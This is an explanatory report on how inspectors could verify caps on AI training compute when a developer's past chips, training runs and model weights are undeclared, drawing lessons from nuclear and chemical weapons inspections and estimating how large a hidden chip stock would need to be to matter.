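# Verifying limits on AI training compute when past compute and existing models are undeclared

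## What must be known before a limit on training compute can be checked

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Governments are interested in it because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because developers can estimate it before training starts. A law or treaty could therefore forbid training runs above some number of FLOP, and inspectors could check compliance. How well they can check depends a good deal on what they know about the compute used and the models trained before inspections began.

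Suppose a developer agrees today to train no further model with more than 10^25 FLOP. It has been buying chips and training models for six years, and nobody outside the company has tracked either. It gives inspectors a list of 40,000 chips at two sites, eleven large training runs, and the eleven models they produced. The inspectors can visit both sites and count the chips, but the list might omit a third site that a subsidiary rents, or a twelfth model stored on a disk elsewhere. The developer could then break the cap while every reading from the two known sites looks normal.

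### Chips, chip-hours and weights

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and those Google and Amazon design, are processors that carry out many multiplications in parallel. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log everything its chips do in chip-hours, with the chip type noted beside each job. The type matters because newer chips do more arithmetic per hour. To add up a mixed stock, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. The ratio between two chips can depend on the number format used, so an agreement would have to fix the conversion rates in advance.

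Chip-hours turn into training compute by a simple product, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe as a way to estimate a developer's compute budget:

$$C = N \times t \times p \times u$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $t$ the time they run in seconds, $p$ the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and $u$ the fraction of that peak the work achieves. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in a format common for training. If $u$ is 0.4, one chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 7 million chip-hours. The developer's 40,000 declared chips, if all are H100s, could supply that in about a week, while a hidden site with 4,000 H100s would need about ten weeks.

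A training run produces a set of model weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further. Further training raises the question of which computation to count. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation behind a model, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights of the deployed model. On that reading, a developer that further trains an old model has to add the old FLOP to the new.

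### Hidden chips, past runs and stored weights

The inspectors in the example do not know how many chips the developer holds, what it has already trained, or which weights it has kept. A different kind of evidence is relevant to each.

Chips are the easiest to account for because they are physical objects that few firms can make. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the usual argument that large collections of chips can be detected, measured and restricted, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Much of the evidence about chips is therefore outside the developer's control. An inspector who distrusts the developer's list could check the records of the manufacturer, sellers and shippers, and look for the building and power supply that a large installation needs.

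A completed training run leaves much less evidence behind. The chips move on to the next job, and ordinarily nothing about them shows what they were used for last year. The remaining evidence includes job logs, electricity bills, intermediate copies of the weights, and the recollections of staff. The developer holds most of this and could have altered it or thrown it away. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, hold independent billing and performance data on their customers, but Erben and colleagues point out that this data is weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same corporate group. They also describe estimating a model's training compute from its test performance. This only helps with models the inspectors have.

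A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Finding an undeclared copy gives inspectors definite evidence, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that no copy exists, since one could be stored in another country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, gives this small storage size as one reason to base verification on chips rather than on data or algorithms.

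Knowing one stock only partly helps inspectors estimate the others. If they can establish how many chips the developer had in each past year, they can set an upper limit on what it could have trained with those chips, though this excludes any capacity it rented. Even an accurate chip count doesn't limit how many copies of a model could exist.

### What the inspectors have to establish

The developer's list of its chips, sites, past runs and models is its opening declaration. Once the inspectors accept an account of what existed on the day monitoring began, that account becomes the baseline against which they judge everything later. To be accepted, it must be both correct and complete. It is correct if what the developer declared is true, for example that there are 40,000 chips at the two sites and that the eleven runs used the stated FLOP. It is complete if the developer left out nothing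 it had to declare. Erben and colleagues make much the same distinction between developers who under-report the compute of a run and developers who never report the run.

Inspectors can test whether the list is correct by checking items on it, and they can learn a lot from a modest random sample. To test whether it is complete, they have to start from other evidence, because the list doesn't show what was left out. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors encountered the same problem.

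Baker and colleagues build both requirements into a framework for checking rules on large-scale AI. They split the job into four subgoals:

- 1.A: the developer's declared uses of compute are accurate, so that it really did the training it claims to have done.
- 1.B: those declared uses have the properties that the rules require, such as staying under a FLOP limit.
- 2.A: known sites have no large undeclared uses.
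- 2.B: there are no hidden sites, and no large scattered collections of chips, that the developer could use for violations.

If all four subgoals are met, the developer has made no large-scale use of compute that breaks the rules. Meeting three does not make up for failing the fourth, because a developer who wants to cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation under three of the subgoals and a 30 percent chance under the fourth, their overall chance is near 30 percent. Baker and colleagues note that a developer might instead spread a violation over several subgoals in pieces too small to notice. They suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal lower than the overall limit, perhaps at half.

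An incomplete baseline does the most damage to subgoal 2.B. A developer can keep chips that it bought before monitoring began, and never declared, in a separate building or in an unlisted room of a known data centre. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that developers can evade almost any limit on the inputs to AI research in the same way, by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

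Missing history affects Subgoal 2.A less, at least for future compute. Once inspectors have counted the chips in a known building, they can work out how many chip-hours it could supply from that day on and ask what each block of hours was used for. They can do this without the building's history, but they would need that history to say what the building did three years ago, when there were no meters to record it.

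The damage to 1.A and 1.B is less obvious. Suppose the developer declares a new run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and performs exactly that run, but starts from the twelfth model, the one in the safe, which had already used 8 × 10^24. The run is half the permitted size, but the resulting model's total of 1.3 × 10^25 exceeds a cumulative cap. Inspectors who replay the opening steps might notice that training did not start from random numbers, but they will pass the run if they check only the amount of new computation. A cap that counts each run separately would allow this, which is a good reason to make caps cumulative. Hidden models are also a problem for tests of behaviour because, as Baker and colleagues observe, one could have a perfect set of tests and still not know about the hidden models that need testing.

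Their framework also covers only large-scale uses of compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. That threshold works for a cap on big training runs but is poorly suited to retained weights, since running an existing model, or adjusting it a little, can take far fewer chips than creating it did. Baker and colleagues concede that the use of a powerful model may not have to be large to be dangerous.

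Better instruments at the declared sites therefore probably add little assurance while the search for hidden chips remains weak. Even an excellent search for chips would do little to show whether anyone holds undeclared model weights from earlier training.

### A company under a regulator, a state facing a rival

How much inspectors can learn about undeclared past compute and existing models depends heavily on who the inspectors are. A regulator dealing with a company in its own territory has the legal power to demand documents under threat of penalty, obtain records from the company's suppliers and question former employees. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document the compute, training time and energy used for each model, and the authorities can request that documentation. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches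 of it.

Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator who only compares documents cannot detect forged records that are consistent with one another, and that direct checking would need access to the hardware. They estimate that around 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the records a European regulator wants may well be under another government's control. A developer could also split its training among several cloud companies, so that none of them would see all of it.

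Most of this leverage disappears between rival states. The party under inspection may be a government, which controls the courts, customs records and police, and can help its companies hide evidence or punish staff who talk. Baker and colleagues therefore require verification to work even against a state determined to conceal its violations. They also point out that if inspectors find an undeclared run at a private firm, they still have to decide whether its government knew. One answer is to oblige governments to report violations on their own territory, so that failing to report one counts against them.

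States will also agree to reveal some things more readily than others. Baker and colleagues judge that declaring who owns which chips is less sensitive than declaring how they are used, because declarations of use contain weights and algorithms that a competitor could exploit at once. Rivals might therefore agree on a baseline record of chips well before they agree on any account of models. Technology may not solve this problem soon. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert estimates for developing hardware-based verification that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

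### Legal thresholds and the position in December 2026

The compute thresholds already in law trigger duties but don't prohibit anything. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met, then assess and reduce the model's risks. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Critics call both numbers arbitrary. Erben and colleagues propose a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and moves as the field advances. If the threshold can move, a developer's opening declaration should state the FLOP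 of each past run, because a declaration that says only "below the limit" would go out of date.

The closest thing to a cap in the United States is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would halt work on systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). The bill would also give a new federal department power to inspect powerful models before release, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that the bill did not get out of committee in the autumn and that Sanders intends to revive it in January.

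As of early December 2026, no binding cap on training compute with a right of inspection appears to exist anywhere. Some companies have restrained themselves. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September and has called for common industry limits. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' statements, reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury Secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI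 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As reported, neither agreement limits training. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

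## How earlier weapons inspectors dealt with incomplete declarations

No inspectorate has yet received an initial declaration of AI chips and models, but nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have received many declarations of weapons and materials, often years after the weapons work began. In South Africa, North Korea, Iraq and Syria, each country's first declaration left out something important. In Iran, inspectors had a good account of the most sensitive material but later lost track of it.

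The nuclear inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material in an initial report. The most important materials are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because either can form the core of a bomb. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235, compared with 0.7 percent in natural uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel and has to be separated from it chemically, a step called reprocessing.

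### South Africa: old records and open doors

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent in its initial report on 30 October. The report covered a closed pilot plant that had made highly enriched uranium but, according to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, did not mention a weapons programme. South Africa had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. It had then melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, finishing ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect.

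There had been claims about a South African bomb for years, so the IAEA's member states asked for a check on completeness. The inspectors relied mainly on a balance. An enrichment plant sorts uranium atoms without creating or destroying any, so the uranium-235 that goes in must equal what comes out:

$$M_F x_F = M_P x_P + M_D x_D + L$$

$M_F$, $M_P$ and $M_D$ are the masses of the uranium feed, the enriched product, and the depleted leftovers. Each $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in that material, and $L$ is the amount lost in the plant. If the operators had made extra enriched uranium and hidden it, the declared amounts on the right would add up to less than the amount on the left.

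South Africa's uranium figures did not match at first. IAEA inspectors suggested in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) that poor measurement could explain this. The plant's managers had tracked the enriched uranium properly but had never set up formal measurement controls for the large amount of depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless. The inspectors therefore checked other records, including transfers between buildings, operating conditions and electricity consumption since 1980. These agreed with one another and with the declared production. In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

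Six months later, on 24 March 1993, President de Klerk told parliament about the weapons. The inspectors had already taken samples at Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari, and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa now disclosed that it had dug two shafts there in the 1970s for underground tests.

The 1992 finding was probably still right about the material, since the declared inventory included the uranium from the weapons. But the declaration left out what that uranium had been used for. An AI developer could similarly declare every chip it owns and leave out a whole series of training runs.

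After the announcement, the inspectors got access to every facility they asked to see, including some they had identified themselves. They audited the uranium transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and the arms company that built the weapons, and compared serial numbers on surviving parts with manufacturing logbooks. They also used thousands of operating records to work out the maximum amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that by September 1993, after 22 missions and more than 150 inspections, the agency judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with that capacity.

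A second enrichment plant still had an unexplained discrepancy, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme. The government had also destroyed most of the programme's papers, finishing the day before de Klerk's speech. The agency could tolerate these gaps because so much other evidence survived. That was partly luck, since safeguards agreements required states to keep records for only five years and many of the South African records went back to the mid-1970s.

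### North Korea: the samples did not match

North Korea submitted its initial report to the IAEA on 4 May 1992. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an excerpt from the agency's official history. It said this was all the plutonium it had ever separated from the fuel of its 5-megawatt reactor, in a single operation in 1990.

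The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste left over from separating it. Plutonium contains several isotopes, in proportions that depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. The waste retains traces in the same proportions, so plutonium and waste from one batch of fuel should match. By July 1992 it was clear that the samples did not match. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared them to two gloves from different pairs. There should be other plutonium to match the waste, and other waste to match the plutonium. The samples also indicated several rounds of reprocessing, but the inspectors could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

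To find out, the inspectors needed the rest of the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures from another government showed two likely stores. One was a building with a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Inspectors had visited it in September 1992, when their hosts told them it had one storey. The other was a site that workers were covering with earth and planting with trees.

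North Korea said that both sites were military and refused further access. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allowed but the agency had never used at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). The inspectors had shown in about two months that the declaration was wrong, but they did not get access to the sites in the next nine months of asking.

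Inspectors could have used the reactor's spent fuel to determine whether North Korea had replaced an earlier load, and so how much plutonium it might have separated. In May 1994 operators began removing the fuel without the measurements the agency had asked for, and in a way that made the fuel's history almost impossible to reconstruct.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its known plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for two power reactors and fuel oil. It did not have to account for the missing plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete. Fischer concludes that Washington decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium already existed, as long as production stopped. The IAEA tried to protect the remaining evidence in the meantime, but Blix (1996) reported no progress on preserving the information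 it would need.

The freeze ended in December 2002, after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium. The agency had estimated in 2000 that verifying the initial report would take three to four years, but North Korea would not discuss a plan for the work. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency never managed to verify the report. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and the agency's last inspectors left in April 2009.

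### Iraq: destroyed weapons that looked like hidden ones

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles for destruction under international supervision. It set up a commission, UNSCOM, to handle this alongside the IAEA. Iraq declared only some of its weapons. According to an account published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it left out two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

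Iraq later said it had secretly destroyed these weapons in the summer of 1991, along with most of the documents about them. It said it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process" with UNSCOM, according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme only in July 1995, after UNSCOM had gathered overwhelming evidence of one. The next month Hussein Kamal, the general who had run the weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents that it said he had kept at his chicken farm, and made new declarations. UNSCOM (1999) told the Security Council that it had to withdraw earlier positive findings because it had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value when making them.

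UNSCOM could not establish how much Iraq had destroyed in 1991. For example, Iraq said that it had destroyed all its VX, a nerve agent, along with the key ingredients, some 150 tonnes of other ingredients, and the records. UNMOVIC (2005) concluded that this destruction eliminated the physical evidence inspectors needed for a complete check and left serious doubt about how much VX Iraq had made and what happened to it.

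Inspections stopped in December 1998 and resumed in November 2002 under UNMOVIC. The new commission sorted about 100 unresolved issues into 29 groups and suggested how Iraq could settle each one. In early March 2003, VX and anthrax were still unresolved. Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, said that Iraqis who knew about the destruction would not give interviews without a tape recorder or an Iraqi witness, unless Iraq had put them forward (UN News, 2003).

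People could read the same gap in the accounts in opposite ways. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the missing material to the Security Council in February 2003 as part of the case that Iraq still had weapons. Blix told the Council that month that unaccounted for did not mean existing, though he could not exclude the possibility. Bayes' rule shows why the evidence couldn't settle the matter. Let $R$ mean that Iraq retained the weapons, $D$ that it destroyed them without records, and $E$ that both weapons and papers are missing. Then

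$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid D)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(D)}$$

Missing weapons and papers are about equally likely under either explanation, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1. Someone who initially thought retention three times as likely as destruction should still think so after learning that they are missing. An unsuccessful search does lower the odds of retention, and it lowers them more if the search was more likely to find retained weapons. If inspectors had a 40 percent chance of finding retained weapons and found none, the odds fall from three to one to 1.8 to one.

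The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. By the time the Security Council ended the UN inspectors' mandate in June 2007, neither UN nor American inspectors had found the weapons that Washington had given as its main reason for the war (GRIP, 2007). Iraq had largely told the truth about destroying its weapons, but had left itself no way to prove it.

An AI developer could put itself in the same position without intending to cheat. Developers routinely delete intermediate copies of weights and sell or scrap old chips. If they do this without records shortly before inspections begin, inspectors can't tell whether the weights and chips were disposed of or hidden. An agreement should therefore forbid undocumented disposal from the day it is signed.

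### Syria: ten years of amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed many people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that verifies the convention. Ships had taken the declared chemicals out of the country by June 2014, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that they had all been destroyed.

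Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons proved incomplete. The OPCW set up a special team in 2014 to examine it, and the team's samples contained chemicals that Syria's account did not explain. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly, and some amendments raised new questions. In 2017 a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, more than three years after Syria had supposedly given up its whole arsenal. By 2024 the team had raised 26 issues, and 19 were still open.

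A decade of sampling and questioning had shown that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but the possible scale of the omission became clearer only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate. In 2025 the OPCW's director general said that more than 100 sites, beyond the 26 Syria had declared, might have had some role in the programme. OPCW teams could now visit such sites, collect documents and talk to people who had worked there.

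### Iran: a good count that went out of date

Iran poses a different problem, because inspectors had a fairly reliable figure for its most sensitive material. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes most of the work needed to reach that level. On 22 June, the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

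Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July 2025, and the inspectors left. In September the two sides agreed on terms for the inspectors' return, but Iran declared the agreement void after UN sanctions came back into force at the end of that month. In November the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the enriched uranium, the unbroken monitoring that saves inspectors from having to find and measure an item again. It could no longer confirm whether the uranium was under rubble, in tunnels, or somewhere else.

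An accepted baseline can therefore become unreliable even if the original count was correct. If inspectors regain access to Iran's uranium, they can at least weigh it and compare the result with the figure from June 2025.

### The Additional Protocol

Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on nuclear material at sites that states had declared. It had the legal power to ask for more, but rarely used it. This approach failed in Iraq, which had pursued a secret weapons programme while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says this near miss drove governments to strengthen the system. A training series from the US laboratory PNNL traces the reforms to South Africa and North Korea as well.

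The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Besides its nuclear material, a state that adopts the protocol has to declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or less if they are already on the site, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of nuclear material.

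These rights address weaknesses in the older system. The building declarations make it harder to hide work next door to an inspected plant, as Iraq had done. The agency can also compare information about equipment and research with a state's account of its material, as it did with old operating records in South Africa. The most important change is probably in how inspectors gain access. Fischer describes the special inspection in North Korea as very confrontational, since asking for one amounted to an accusation. Under the protocol, access to unusual places is routine, so a request for it is much less accusatory. Several proposals for AI would give inspectors similar rights.

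The protocol is voluntary, however, and a state can stop applying it, as Iran did in February 2021, four years before the bombing. The protocol also does little to recover destroyed evidence. If North Korea had accepted such a protocol in 1995, inspectors might have reached the waste sites, but the reactor fuel would still have been in disorder.

### How far the comparison works for chips and weights

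Baker argued early on that nuclear experience gives some grounds for optimism about AI verification. For each of three kinds of nuclear treaty, he found no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system, though weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. He argued that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The preparation would include ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets. He also recommended starting with an incomplete system whose powers governments could expand quickly.

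The track record should be treated with some caution because it omits any violations that nobody discovered. Baker also limited his argument to training on large numbers of specialised chips with built-in verification mechanisms. An undeclared stock of chips made before such mechanisms existed would need another method. His advice about expandable powers fits the five cases well, because in each of them the inspectors' progress depended on their access.

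The comparison is closest for chips, since inspectors can draw up a balance for them as they did for uranium. Chips are easier to count because they come in whole units with serial numbers, while the South African balance depended on careless measurements of depleted uranium. But chips leave no radiation or contamination, so swabbing a building's surfaces will not show that 5,000 of them were there last year. Inspectors have to rely mostly on production and sales records, which people can falsify or lose, whereas North Korea could not alter the isotopes in its waste to match its declaration.

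Past training runs resemble the operation of an enrichment plant, and old electricity records could help inspectors check them, as they did in South Africa. However, no physical law links the chip-hours a site used to the models it declares, and a training run leaves nothing like the waste from North Korea's reprocessing. Inspectors would therefore rely much more on the developer's own logs than they did on plant records in South Africa, where they could also test the uranium itself.

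The comparison with uranium mostly fails for model weights, because the same weights can be in a declared store and a hidden one at once. Inspectors in South Africa could show that all the highly enriched uranium supplied to the weapons programme had been returned. Inspectors can't account for weights this way, because copying a file uses up nothing and need not leave any record outside the machines involved. If monitoring of a data centre lapses, as nuclear monitoring did in Iran, finding the original weights in place afterwards does not show whether someone copied them in the meantime.

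Destruction is also weaker evidence for model weights than for weapons, because weights can be copied. In South Africa, the IAEA's team wanted sensitive weapon parts damaged so thoroughly that rebuilding one would be no quicker or cheaper than making a new one. Inspectors could watch a developer destroy a drive holding a trillion-weight model that thoroughly, but one surviving copy would restore the model in minutes. Supervised destruction would have resolved the doubts about Iraq's missiles, but supervised deletion of weights would leave the same doubt as Iraq's secret destruction of VX.

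Undeclared chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, and a hidden model loses its advantage as better ones become common, which partly helps inspectors. Uranium-235, by contrast, has a half-life of about 700 million years, so Iran's stock will be as useful for a weapon in 2050 as it was in 2025. How quickly hidden chips and models become less useful determines how large a hidden stock inspectors can safely miss.

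## How large a hidden stock would have to be to matter

No search will find every chip or every copy of a model, so inspectors need a detection goal before they start. The goal specifies the smallest hidden stock they must be able to find and how soon they must find it. Without one, nobody can judge whether a search has been thorough enough.

### The nuclear model

The IAEA bases its goals on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs less. By the agency's figures, Iran held more than ten significant quantities of enriched uranium in June 2025.

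The time limit depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium could go into a bomb within weeks, so the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month. It allows three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for uranium that needs further enrichment.

These figures are planning targets, and a state that hides one kilogram of plutonium has still broken its agreement. They tell the agency how much inspection to pay for. Suppose inspectors want a 90 percent chance of finding a hidden stock within $m$ months, and each month's search has the same independent chance $q$ of success. They need

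$$1-(1-q)^m \geq 0.9$$

With a year to search, a monthly chance of 17 percent is enough. With three months, they need 54 percent.

An AI agreement could define a significant hidden stock as the number of chips needed to finish a forbidden training run before inspectors would expect to find them.

### How many chips a forbidden run takes

The formula $C = N \times t \times p \times u$ shows what a hidden stock could do. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed $p$ of 10^15 operations per second and a utilisation $u$ of 40 percent, one day gives

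$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Such a stock would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three days. It would reach 10^26, the figure in the California and New York laws, in about 29 days, and 3 × 10^26 in 90 days. The same calculation for other stocks gives:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | FLOP in one year |
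|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 500,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 6.3 × 10^27 |

Utilisation matters as much as the number of chips. If the 100,000 chips ran at only 20 percent utilisation, they would need 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and at 10 percent they would need 116 days.

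To get a detection goal, inspectors can turn the formula round. If $C^*$ is the forbidden amount of compute and $T$ is the time they expect to need to find a hidden site, the smallest stock that matters is

$$N^* = \frac{C^*}{p \times u \times T}$$

For a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a search time of 90 days, $N^*$ is about 32,000 chips. If the search takes a year, $N^*$ falls to about 8,000. For a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the numbers are about 3,200 and 800. Inspectors who search slowly therefore have to look for much smaller sites, which are harder to find.

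The cost of a hidden stock gives some idea of who could hide one. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* gives a figure of about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar for an H100, which works out at about $45,000 a chip. At that price, 32,000 chips would cost about $1.5 billion before buildings and power, and 800 would cost $36 million, so a regulator enforcing a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to worry about fairly small companies. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cites a report that one smuggler handled an order for servers with 2,400 H100s, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months.

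### Scattered chips

H100-equivalents measure processing speed, which *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) treats as the measure most directly relevant to training and a strong proxy for the capacity to run models. But the unit doesn't account for the connections between chips, which matters here because a violator might spread chips across many small rooms to avoid attention.

Chips training one model together must repeatedly exchange updates to its weights. Inside a data centre, they do this over very fast links. Suppose two sites share a connection of 10 gigabits per second and are training a model with a trillion weights, or two terabytes. Sending the full set once takes about 27 minutes. If the sites did this after every ten seconds of work, the chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent if they did it after every four hours of work. But with less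 frequent exchanges, the two copies drift further apart, so each operation tends to improve the model less.

The biggest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. That run used proper AI chips, not consumer devices. The post cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take about 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. Someone could hardly use that many in secret.

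For a cap on single large runs, inspectors could therefore give scattered chips less weight than chips at one site. The reduction should be small, because the 0.1 percent figure describes what people have tried so far, and few of them had a strong reason to hide. It should not apply to work that needs little communication between sites, such as running many copies of an existing model or small experiments. A hundred rooms with 100 chips each can do such work nearly as well as one building with 10,000.

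### What retained weights add

The calculations so far assume that the violator starts from nothing, but a developer that kept an undeclared model could continue training it. If that model has already used 7 × 10^25 FLOP of training, reaching a total of 10^26 takes another 3 × 10^25. The 100,000 chips would need nine days instead of 29. For a search time of 90 days, the smallest stock that matters falls from 32,000 chips to about 9,600.

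Distillation can save more compute. The developer has a strong model produce answers, reasoning or other text, and trains a second model to imitate them. The second model can be much smaller and take far less compute to train than the first did. The strong model doesn't have to be hidden, since a violator could send questions to a model that someone else is running legally. In *Plan A*, a list of research problems, Larsen (2026) asks for better ways to bound how much capability a project could gain like this. Until someone finds one, any chip threshold that assumes training from scratch is probably too high.

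Simply running the old model needs the fewest chips. Producing one token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word, takes about two operations per weight. If 1,000 H100s run a trillion-weight model at 10 percent of peak speed, they produce about 50,000 tokens a second, roughly the output of 25,000 fast typists. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same chips almost eight years. The smallest useful installation is some 25 to 30 chips, because the weights fill two terabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

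A retained model is closer to a finished bomb than to a stock of uranium, because one copy is a significant quantity and a violator with chips at hand could use it within hours. No inspectorate could promise to find a two-terabyte file that quickly. A realistic detection goal would still be a number of chips, but that number would depend on the best model a party might have kept. If inspectors can't rule out a retained model that would be dangerous merely to run, a few hundred hidden chips could matter.

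### How the quantity changes from year to year

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Published estimates of the rate vary, but their range includes a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. Ten thousand hidden chips could then train a model with that capability in 11 days instead of 289, and the 90-day detection goal would fall from 32,000 chips to about 1,200.

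An agreement might slow this research. In a discussion that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, opened on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, one commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If the yearly factor dropped from three to 1.7, the hidden stock large enough to matter would still shrink about 200-fold over a decade. Another commenter estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. In that case, a small hidden project could not use most of the new methods, and the threshold would shrink much more slowly. Nobody seems to have measured this share well enough to base a treaty on it. Setting the inspectors' goal at a fixed number of chips would therefore be a mistake, and they would need to revise it every year or so.

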